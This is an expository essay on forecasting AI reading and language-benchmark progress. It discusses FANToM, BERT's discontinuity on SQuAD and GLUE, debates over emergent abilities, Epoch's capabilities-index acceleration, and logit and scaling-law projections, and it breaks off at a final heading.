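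Training can improve a model's ability to translate a language it has not seen before. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model with 4 billion parameters for good translations from little-known languages. The prompts included dictionary entries, examples and grammar passages. The model's score on Kalamang, another little-known language that was not in the training data, rose from 25.6 to 34.6. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations raised it only to 28.6. The model had apparently learned to make better use of the materials, though the scores do not show whether the grammar passages contributed.

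None of these studies gives a Kalamang score for a leading model of 2026. Such a score would be harder to interpret, because the grammar book is freely available online and newer models may have trained on it. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) shows how earlier training on a language can make scores misleading. It gave models texts with English translations and asked them to work out features of the language's grammar. GPT-5.6 Luna did at least as well without the translations, evidently because it recognized the language and answered from memory.

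Even a perfect score on Kalamang would not settle the dispute with Bender and Koller, because the model links Kalamang words to English words, and both are forms. Bender and Koller considered a similar case, in which a system learns to translate from separate texts in two languages. They wrote that if such a system became accurate enough, we might have to conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding.

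### Who knows what in a conversation

Bender and Koller argue that a listener also has to guess what the speaker knows and wants. FANToM, which Kim and colleagues published in late 2023, tests part of this ability. The model reads a conversation among several people in which someone leaves or arrives late, and the others share information in that person's absence. It then answers questions about what each participant believes, who could answer a given question and who has access to a piece of information. On the strictest measure, it gets credit only if it correctly answers all of these questions about the same piece of information.

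GPT-4 had the best strict score in 2023, at 12.3%, while graduate students scored 87.5%. In 2026, an independent tester gave 174 of the 870 sets of questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All four scored above 60%. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 67.4%, which closed almost three-quarters of the gap between GPT-4 and the graduate students. Part of the rise may come from a change in scoring, because the tester replaced the original scoring program with a language model that is better at judging free-form answers. The tester did not run GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

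The strict measure makes small differences look large. If a set had five questions and errors were independent, GPT-5.5's score would correspond to about 92% accuracy on each question and the students' to about 97%, because $0.924^5 \approx 0.67$ and $0.974^5 \approx 0.88$. In fact, the models did much better on questions with two possible answers than on questions that required listing everyone who knew something, while people did about equally well on both.

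Some of the models' mistakes were failures to follow the conversation. Before Nathaniel joined one conversation, Josue described volunteering in a village in Ecuador, but Claude Opus 4.8 assumed Nathaniel knew about it. GPT-5.5 made the opposite error with another group, leaving out a participant who had clearly heard what was said.

Other failures may be faults in the test. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in, says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina has not heard about the tradition. One model answered that he thinks she has, which is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena. Without a count of such items, we can't say how much of the remaining 20-point gap a better model could close.

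### What the dispute means for a forecast

The claim that text alone can't teach meaning implies no ceiling on scores for SQuAD, FANToM or a test of long documents, where both the questions and the answers are text. A ceiling estimated from faulty reference answers is much more useful to a forecaster. Past results also give little reason to lower a forecast because a test seems to require real understanding. Researchers once thought the Winograd puzzles required it, and GPT-4's low score on FANToM was out of date within three years.

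The argument could matter more for tests that require a system to connect words with things, such as following spoken directions through a building or choosing the right tool from a description. If scores on these tests stayed low while scores on text-only tests kept rising, that would be some evidence for Bender and Koller's view, but not conclusive evidence, because the systems might also have trouble with vision or movement.

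A sceptic can turn the argument into a testable forecast by naming a test, a score, a date and a kind of training, as in "No model will match the graduate students on FANToM's strict measure by the end of 2028." The claim that "models do not really understand conversations" can't be tested unless the sceptic also says what a model would have to do to count as understanding them.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "understanding". If it means linking language to intentions and things in the world, a system could answer every question about a new novel correctly without understanding it. The same system would understand the novel if the word means answering such questions reliably. People who disagree about the definition can still expect the same scores. The third sense of "breakthrough", reliable reading of long, new texts, depends only on the answers, so a forecaster can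 estimate when it will arrive without choosing a definition.

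## Testing the record for a sudden jump

BERT is the most obvious candidate for a sudden jump in the reading record because it set new records on both SQuAD and GLUE in October 2018. Its gain on SQuAD equaled only about four months of progress at the earlier rate, and the GLUE record before BERT is too short to show reliably whether progress jumped there. Other claims of sudden change concern abilities that seem to appear only when models reach a certain size, and a general index of AI progress that began to rise faster in 2024.

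### How to measure a jump

The usual measure comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which the research group wrote for a study of sudden advances in the history of technology. It first works out how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the advance. It then subtracts the years that actually passed since the last record, because some progress was due in that time anyway:

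$$\text{size in years} = \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}}{r} - t$$

Here $s_{\text{new}}$ is the new record, $s_{\text{old}}$ the previous one, $r$ the earlier yearly rate and $t$ the number of years between the two records. In AI Impacts' example, the previous record is 600 units, the earlier rate is 2 units a year, and a new development reaches 800 units five years later. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once, the discontinuity is zero.

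For a reading benchmark, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one test, one version of it and one score, such as F1, and list the best result at each date.
2. Choose the part of the record that represents the earlier trend, and decide whether it looks more like a steady yearly gain or steady percentage growth.
3. For a steady yearly gain, divide the difference between the first and last scores in that part by the years between them. This gives $r$.
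4. Apply the formula to the new record.
5. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable starting dates and trend shapes, and see whether the answer holds.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It doesn't assess a record with fewer than two earlier scores, because a trend needs at least two. It calls a discontinuity robust only if a researcher judges that the new record clearly departs from an established trend, rather than from a sparse or noisy one. The fifth step above can make that judgement less subjective.

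Whether a record shows a sudden jump can depend on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked at the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. Assuming linear or exponential growth, it found eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years in one measure of size and six in another. Assuming hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises, it found none of more than ten years.

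A forecaster should also expect large discontinuities to be rare. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) describes the base rate across all technologies as extremely low, though it considers the case of advanced AI an open question. The group's case studies can't supply an exact frequency, because the group mostly investigated cases that already looked discontinuous.

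### BERT on SQuAD

On Stanford's leaderboard, a Microsoft system scored 88.5 F1 on 3 January 2018 and another scored 91.7 on 26 September. That is a gain of 3.2 points in 0.73 years, or 4.4 points a year. BERT scored 93.2 nine days later, so

$$\frac{93.2 - 91.7}{4.4} - 0.025 \approx 0.32 \text{ years}$$

BERT was therefore about four months ahead of the trend. If the trend starts in June 2016, when the best system scored 51.0, the rate before BERT is almost 18 points a year, and BERT was only about three weeks ahead.

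This calculation has a weakness, because F1 can't exceed 100. At 4.4 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would have required a gain of about 44 points when only 8.3 were left, so no system could have produced one. A fairer version measures how fast errors fell. The gap between systems' F1 scores and 100 shrank from 11.5 points to 8.3 between January and September, and BERT cut it to 6.8. If errors fall by a constant percentage each year, BERT was about five months ahead of the trend, or about six months if the true ceiling is 96 rather than 100. All four estimates are under a year, so the conclusion that BERT was not a discontinuity on SQuAD doesn't depend on the choice of trend.

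### BERT on GLUE

GLUE was six months old when BERT arrived. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019) reports that the best system scored 69 at launch and BERT scored 80.5 in October 2018. OpenAI's first GPT model had scored 72.8 in June 2018. The trend before BERT therefore rests on two scores two months apart, the minimum that AI Impacts accepts.

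The table shows how much the answer depends on them. The first two rows use published figures, which differ because Nangia and Bowman give the launch score as 70.0 instead of 69. The third row is a hypothetical case in which OpenAI's model never appears and the best score in June is 69.1, an invented figure.

| Launch score, April | Best score, June | Earlier rate (points a year) | BERT's gain (points) | Size of the discontinuity |
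|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.0 | 72.8 | 22.8 | 7.7 | none |
| 70.0 | 72.8 | 16.8 | 7.7 | 1.5 months |
| 69.0 | 69.1 (invented) | 0.6 | 11.4 | 18.7 years |

BERT's score is the same in every row, but the presence of one rival paper determines whether there is a substantial discontinuity or none by AI Impacts' thresholds. The third row is plausible because a new leaderboard often has few entries in its first months, so a near-flat start may just mean that few teams have tried the test.

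One remedy is to use a longer record of something closely related. When AI Impacts assessed the *Great Eastern*, an enormous Victorian steamship, it had no long series for ship size in general, so it used the record of Royal Navy ships. Several of GLUE's tasks are older than GLUE, so their separate records could be used in the same way. Another check is to compare the gain with later progress. The best GLUE average rose by 7.1 points in the eight months after BERT, so BERT's gain of 7.7 points equals about nine months of progress at that later rate, which is a big step for one system but far less than ten years of progress.

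### Abilities that seem to appear at a certain size

The formula fails if the earlier scores are flat. On GLUE's pronoun task, the best score did not move for about a year before Microsoft reframed the puzzles, so the earlier rate was zero and the discontinuity is infinite. This result means little, since part of the difficulty came from how GLUE had divided the data.

Researchers have found many other tasks on which scores stay flat and then rise, usually by comparing models of different sizes rather than systems from different years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance until training compute reaches a certain level, then climb well above chance. Someone who extrapolated from the smaller models would not have predicted the climb.

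One of their examples is WiC, the SuperGLUE task of deciding whether a word has the same sense in two contexts. Guessing scores 50%. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better at any size. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI suggested that its left-to-right design might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that could use context on both sides. DeepMind's Chinchilla also stayed at chance with about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations of training compute. Google's PaLM then scored above chance with about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations and 540 billion parameters, although it too read from left to right. The design explanation had seemed reasonable, but a forecaster who accepted it would have expected more compute not to help.

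Scores on individual tasks can jump suddenly even when the overall score doesn't, because the average can look smooth if the jumps happen at different model sizes. GPT-3's SuperGLUE average rose steadily with model size while its WiC score stayed flat.

A steep rise on a chart of compute can also correspond to gradual progress from year to year, especially if developers release models of intermediate size, because training compute takes time to grow. Over the past decade, it grew roughly fivefold a year on average. At that rate, the tenfold increase from PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version to its largest would take about 17 months. On MMLU, Wei and colleagues report that models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations or fewer did no better than guessing, and that models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did substantially better. That increase would take more than two years at the same rate.

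The model size at which an ability appears can also change. Wei and colleagues note that in one family of Google models, instruction tuning lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at a much larger size. Another team soon got the same benefit from smaller models with a different design. Better training data can lower the required size too.

#### The argument about scoring

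Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" while linear or continuous ones show smooth, predictable change.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. Long lists of swaps are so difficult because the same arithmetic applies to them.

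| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.70 adds less than three points to the score for whole answers. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.99, a slightly smaller improvement, adds 79 points. A small test can hide the early progress. On a test of 100 questions, a model with an accuracy of 0.60 per token would, more than half the time, get no answer completely right and receive the same score as a model that had learned nothing.

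The argument also applies to multiple-choice questions, though for a different reason. Suppose a question has two options and successive models give the correct one a probability of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.55. Accuracy is 0, 0 and 1, because a model gets credit only when it gives the correct option the higher probability. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and the scores here are 0.98, 0.61 and 0.41, so they improve with each model, even between the first two, where accuracy stays at 0.

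Wei and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that scoring long answers by exact match may make gradual improvement look like emergence. But they considered this at best part of the explanation, because abilities also seem to emerge on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. They also measured the probability that models gave to the correct answers on six tasks that looked emergent. This probability improved even among small models that scored close to chance.

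#### Cases that stay abrupt

Some jumps remain when the score is changed. Du and colleagues tested Schaeffer's explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by plotting ability against pretraining loss instead of model size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$, and it falls to 0.69 if the probability is 0.50. They tested versions of their models saved during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, and scored them by accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three scores began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level.

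This is strong evidence that harsh scoring can't fully explain the jump, because two of the three scores give credit for small gains in probability. Pretraining loss falls quite regularly as compute grows, so a developer who knows the threshold for a task can still estimate when a planned model will cross it. This is difficult for tasks that no model can yet do, because nobody knows their thresholds.

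*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) points to chance during training as another cause. The researchers trained the same kind of model repeatedly with different random seeds, which set details such as the model's starting values. In one test, the models had to add numbers longer than those in their training examples. The runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned the task well and those that hadn't.

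To check whether exact match had created the clusters, the researchers scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.50, its score is 0.69, the loss on the last token. As with exact match, one bad token is enough to give the whole answer a bad score, but this score changes gradually as that token improves. The two clusters still appeared when answers were scored this way.

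Suppose 10% of training runs learn an ability at one model size and 60% learn it at the next. The average success rate rises from 10% to 60%, although each run either has the ability or lacks it. A developer that trains one large model may then see a jump that a second run would not have produced. These experiments used small models on artificial tasks. Leading models cost too much for anyone to train dozens of copies, so we don't know how much of their progress comes from this kind of luck.

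*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes a third explanation, from Lu and colleagues, who concluded that supposedly emergent abilities result from a combination of in-context learning (using the examples in a prompt), memory and knowledge of language. If so, a model may suddenly improve on a task because it has become good enough at following examples, without having acquired a separate skill.

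The dispute continues. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still regards emergent abilities as hard to foresee from smaller models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their suddenness as contested. A forecaster can use both kinds of score. A smooth score is better for predicting when an ability will arrive, but a strict score may be closer to what users need, because a solicitor can't do much with a contract summary that gets one clause in ten wrong. An ability can improve predictably for years on the smooth score and still become useful within a few months.

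### Early warnings

Among small models, the probability of correct answers rises while accuracy is still flat, which is an early sign of improvement. But Wei and colleagues say their analysis did not let them predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply. Asking each question many times can reveal a little more, because 10,000 attempts can detect a 0.6% success rate that 100 attempts can miss.

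Snell and colleagues proposed a more direct method in 2024. They took models of several sizes that did no better than guessing on a task when given a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tuned them on the task with different numbers of training examples. Fine-tuned models start to do better than guessing at a smaller size than prompted models do, and more training examples lower that size further. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve to this relationship and extended it towards no fine-tuning to estimate the size at which a prompted model will start to do better than guessing.

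They checked the method on four tests where larger models had already succeeded, including MMLU and CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. In some cases it correctly predicted success for models trained with up to four times as much compute as those used for the prediction. If compute grows fivefold a year, that gives up to about ten months' warning, which is enough for a developer planning its next model but too little for a five-year forecast.

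The method also needs a family of models in different sizes, and suitable training examples. Outsiders can apply it to open models but usually not to the leading commercial ones. Training examples for a task such as judging claims about whole novels would be expensive to produce because people would have to read the books.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

An acceleration, unlike a discontinuity, is a lasting change in the rate of progress. The research organisation Epoch AI found one in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model. The best score on the index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration.

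The estimate is based on 17 record-setting models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 possible dates for it, and found that 8 April 2024 fitted best. When Epoch resampled the data, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalized the extra complexity. Epoch did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve. It did the research behind the index with Google DeepMind, which also funded the work, and its account of that research acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single breakpoint suggests.

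Later work links the change to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The pattern that best fit those three was a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. The fourth measure, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6.

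#### The size of the jump

AI Impacts' formula can be applied to this jump as well. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the index in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024 with 130.0, which gives an earlier rate of 3.0 points a year. In September 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6:

$$\frac{136.6 - 130.0}{3.0} - 0.23 \approx 2.0 \text{ years}$$

Epoch's fitted lines give a smaller estimate. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at about 132.6. That 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at 6 points a year. The two estimates differ mainly because GPT-4 was well above the fitted line for its date, so a trend that starts from GPT-4 looks too slow. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. By either estimate, reasoning models brought a real jump in the index,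 but it was far smaller than ten years of progress.

#### What the index mixes

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the index compares models that took different tests. Each model has a capability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the published results, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

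The visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, for example, have a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model at 150 should score about 72% on them, and a model at 160 about 96%. On a hypothetical reading test from 2019 with a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.15, the same models should score 98.9% and 99.8%. The reading test therefore hardly distinguishes two models that the puzzles separate easily.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, only a few of which are mainly about reading. One is Fiction.liveBench, which asks about long stories. Older ones include SuperGLUE, WinoGrande, Adversarial NLI (an entailment test) and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. At least SuperGLUE and WinoGrande no longer separate the best models. Much of the list is mathematics, programming, puzzles and computer-use tasks. The index can therefore rise quickly while reading improves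 slowly, and a jump in reading alone might barely affect it.

Epoch warns that the acceleration may not be general, because the three measures that sped up focus on programming and mathematics, the subjects best suited to training by reward. Reading is less suited to it because a program can't easily check whether a model has understood a character's motives. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overstate some models' abilities.

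A separate index for reading would help, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Epoch scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so they can't show whether progress in one field has sped up over the long term. They can only show one-off jumps, or a family of models that is unusually good or bad in one field.

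Epoch also points to a similar acceleration, of 40% from October 2024, in METR's time horizons. These measure the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR's results are among the 59 benchmarks in the current index and they too depend heavily on programming.

#### A check on long documents

To find a sudden jump in reading ability, a forecaster needs scores on the same test from successive years. Few tests of long documents have such a record. Anthropic's results on MRCR rose sharply within a few months, but with only two scores from one company, a forecaster can't compare that gain with an earlier rate of progress.

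Researchers can reconstruct a record by running older models on a new test and dating each score by the model's release. The VELD-QA results allow a rough version of this. Given whole PDF files, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, scored 56.0%, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 72.0%, a gain of about 15 points a year. Claude Opus 5.5 came out about five months after GPT-5.5 and scored 79.1%. At the earlier rate, that 7.1-point gain would have taken a little under six months, so Claude Opus 5.5 was less than a month ahead of the trend.

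Gemini 2.5 Pro may not have been the best model of its time on this test. If another model from early 2025 would have scored 64%, the earlier rate would be only about 7.5 points a year, and Claude Opus 5.5 would be about six months ahead. The earlier rate also comes from only two scores, the fewest that can give a rate, as it did for GLUE. Running the best model from each half-year since 2023 on the same files would be a much better test, and anyone with access to those models could do it.

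## Extending the trend

A forecaster who has measured the past rate of progress can project it forward over time or training compute. Percentage points are a poor unit for this because each point gets harder to gain as scores near the ceiling. The logit scale works better because it accounts for the ceiling. Even on that scale, projections are more reliable for averages over many tests than for single tests.

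### Projecting a score over time

Suppose the best system on a test scored 70% a year ago and scores 80% now. A straight line gives 90% next year, 100% the year after and an impossible 110% after that. The line is probably too optimistic well before then, because going from 70% to 80% removed a third of the errors, while going from 80% to 90% means removing half of those that remain, which tend to be on harder items. Over a few weeks, this error hardly matters. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), a system for rating tests, extends scores in a straight line only 30 days ahead and gives the result a low weight.

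For longer periods, a forecaster can convert each score to its logit, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit of 0.70 is 0.85 and the logit of 0.80 is 1.39, a rise of 0.54 in a year. If the logit rises by the same amount each year, it will be 1.93 next year and 2.46 the year after, after rounding. The formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a logit $x$ back into a score, which gives projections of 87% and 92%. These scores follow an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve or sigmoid, that flattens as it approaches 100%.

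If wrong reference answers put the ceiling at $c$ instead of 100%, the formula becomes $\ln(p/(c-p))$. With a ceiling of 94%, the same two scores give projections of 86% and then 90%. The table shows how the projection changes with the ceiling.

| Ceiling (%) | Score in one year (%) | Score in two years (%) | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87.3 | 92.2 | 1.5 |
| 97 | 86.8 | 91.1 | 1.7 |
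| 94 | 86.3 | 89.9 | 2.0 |
| 91 | 85.6 | 88.4 | 3.2 |

The forecasts for next year differ by less than two points, but the forecast dates for reaching 90% differ by 1.7 years. If the ceiling is 90% or lower, scores will never reach 90%. A forecast of when scores will get close to the ceiling therefore depends heavily on how well the forecaster knows the ceiling.

Some researchers estimate the ceiling by fitting curves to the best scores over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gets a ceiling of 94% for MMLU this way, which is consistent with the number of faulty questions in the test. For HumanEval, a programming test, it gets 104%, which is above the maximum possible score. The method can identify a ceiling only once scores have clearly begun to level off, so it is least reliable before then, when forecasters most need an estimate.

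On multiple-choice tests, the formula also has to account for the score from guessing, $g$, and becomes $\ln((p-g)/(c-p))$. If scores on a four-option test rise from 30% to 35% in a year, extending the trend with the plain logit gives about 12 more years to reach 90%, while the version that subtracts the 25% for guessing gives about 5.

A trend based on only two scores is also unreliable. On a test of 500 items, chance typically moves a score of 70% or 80% by about two points. If the true scores in the first example were 72% and 79%, the wait for 90% would be 2.3 years instead of 1.5, and if they were 68% and 81%, it would be 1.1 years. Using scores from more dates reduces this error.

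SuperGLUE scores show how far off a projection can be. The best score rose from 71.5 in May 2019 to 90.3 in January 2021. Extending a straight line through those two scores gives 110 for October 2022, and doing the same with their logits, assuming a ceiling of 100, gives 97. The best score that month was actually 91.3. The true ceiling may have been well below 100, and developers also had less reason to work on the test once they had passed the human baseline.

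### From compute to score

A projection over time assumes that developers will keep adding compute, data and new ideas at the same pace as before. A projection from compute estimates what a model trained with a given number of operations would score, so the forecaster has to judge separately when developers will have that much compute.

The calculation usually has two steps, as *Blu-WERP* (2025), a paper on preparing training text, explains. The first step predicts the loss, or prediction error, from the training compute $C$:

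$$L = E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Researchers find $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ by fitting the curve to small models. The second step converts the loss into a test score with a logistic curve that starts at the score for guessing. A typical version is

$$\text{score} = g + \frac{1-g}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is.

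The table gives a worked example for an invented four-option test. $E$ is 1.70, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the loss above that level. $L_0$ is 2.05 and $k$ is 10.

| Training compute (operations) | Predicted loss | Predicted score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 2.30 | 31 |
| $10^{23}$ | 2.12 | 50 |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.99 | 73 |
| $10^{25}$ | 1.91 | 86 |

If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, each row comes about 17 months after the one above it. A small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted score. If the loss at $10^{24}$ operations turns out to be 2.04 instead of 1.99, the predicted score falls from 73% to 64%.

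*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes the second step as too rigid because that step assumes average loss alone can predict the score on every task. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is better at predicting novels and the other is better at predicting code. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss do have similar abilities, even if they differ in size and design, as long as they were trained on the same data. This condition makes commercial models harder to forecast, because developers can change the training data from one model to the next.

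### Finnveden's forecast from GPT-3

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) is an early projection of this kind. OpenAI had published scores on dozens of tests for eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3. Finnveden sorted the tests into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible score. He had to estimate the best possible score, and set it about 5 points above the human score where one existed. He then fitted straight lines and logistic curves to the scores against the logarithm of the loss, and used OpenAI's published formulas to estimate how much compute a lower loss would take.

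Most categories, including most that tested language, improved at similar rates. GPT-3 did best on tasks that ask for a missing word or the right ending to a passage, which resemble its training. It was weaker than the best fine-tuned systems of the time on questions about a paragraph. On Adversarial NLI, whose writers looked for items that models got wrong, only the largest model had begun to improve, so Finnveden did not extrapolate that category.

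He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times as much compute, and more likely than not 100,000 to a million times as much. Allowing for better software and possible limits such as a shortage of data, he thought they might take about a tenth as much compute as that. He expected straight lines to be too optimistic for scores above 90%, and logistic curves somewhat too pessimistic.

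Google's 2022 results for PaLM, which had about eight times GPT-3's training compute, allowed a first check of the trend. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden compared them with the logistic curves he had fitted to the GPT-3 results alone. The average score was on its curve, as were reading and common-sense reasoning. SuperGLUE was above its curve, and the Winograd pronoun puzzles and missing-word tasks were below theirs. Finnveden put little weight on the average, because the choice of categories was arbitrary. He also found a result on the curve slightly disappointing, because two years of better methods should have lifted PaLM above it.

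His formulas for the loss were out of date by then. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla had shown that developers could get a lower loss from the same compute by training smaller models on more text, which implied faster progress than he had projected.

Later results are harder to compare because developers stopped reporting most of these tests. If compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-3's release in May 2020, it would have reached 1,000 times GPT-3's level in late 2024 and would reach 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's level between mid-2027 and late 2028. With the tenfold allowance for software, that second period would start in early 2026 instead. On DROP, one of the reading tests in the forecast, DeepSeek's R1 came within about four points of the experts in January 2025. That date is near the early end of Finnveden's range, but one test isn't enough to tell whether his forecast for the average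 was too slow.

### Single tests and averages

Averages are easier to predict than single scores because some of the forecasting errors cancel out. If forecasts for 25 tests are each typically off by 15 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast for their average is typically off by only 3. Errors that affect all the tests, such as a wrong estimate of the loss, don't cancel. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicted the average error over many tasks from the loss, but left predicting single tasks to later work.

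*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined each of the 46 tasks in that study separately. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly. The 39% is a strict count because it includes only tasks whose scores formed nearly a straight line when plotted against a suitably rescaled loss. Scores that stay flat and then rise may still follow a logistic curve, but a forecaster can't fit that curve reliably before the rise begins.

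The text used to measure the loss can also change the result. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on different collections of text. Which models seemed to improve sooner depended on whether the researchers measured the loss on web pages or computer code. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, scores showed a clear trend in one set of models but none in another, whose losses covered too narrow a range for the trend to be visible.

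Short projections can still be accurate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits scores directly to compute, without predicting loss first. For models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used for the fit, its predictions were off by less than 3 points on average. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is about 14 months ahead. The fit left out scores less than 5 points above guessing, so the method can't predict when an ability that small models lack will appear. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) repeatedly predicted its largest model's results on one benchmark from smaller models. The forecasts were useful if the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the large model's compute, or a little under three years of growth at the same rate.

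### Using the scores of public models

Most forecasters can't train their own series of models, but they can use published ones. In a 2024 study, Owen fitted curves of score against compute using public models from different developers. Some developers get much better results than others from the same compute, which makes this approach difficult.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by predicting a model's score on one test from its scores on others. The paper uses the results of 77 models on eight common tests, including MMLU and WinoGrande. Three numbers per model capture about 97% of the variation in these results, and the first, a measure of general ability, captures nearly 80%. To predict scores on a new task, Ruan and colleagues fit a logistic curve to a weighted sum of the three numbers.

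They fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that had seemed to show abrupt gains, including questions in Persian and unscrambling words, the predictions were much better than those based on compute. In May 2024 they also published predictions for future models, and four months later they reported that these had held up on 20 new models. They also successfully predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, but this is weaker evidence because they had only one or two strong models to test the prediction on.

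This method could help forecast reading scores. Ruan and colleagues got almost the same results from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47, so someone with a new test of long documents could run it on a dozen open models and estimate how a stronger one would do. To estimate when a model might do that well, the forecaster would also have to project its scores on the common tests, several of which no longer separate the best models.

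Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined whether the relation between compute and scores stays the same over time. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed after fine-tuning and other further training. They fitted these estimates to models from one period and checked them on models from the next, using periods that ended between June 2024 and March 2025.

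The limit held on four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro and MuSR, which requires models to draw conclusions from short stories such as murder mysteries. Newer models kept exceeding it on difficult mathematics. The checks covered only amounts of compute used in both periods, so they show that the relation was stable for a few months, but not that it extends to much larger models.

### A theory of ceilings

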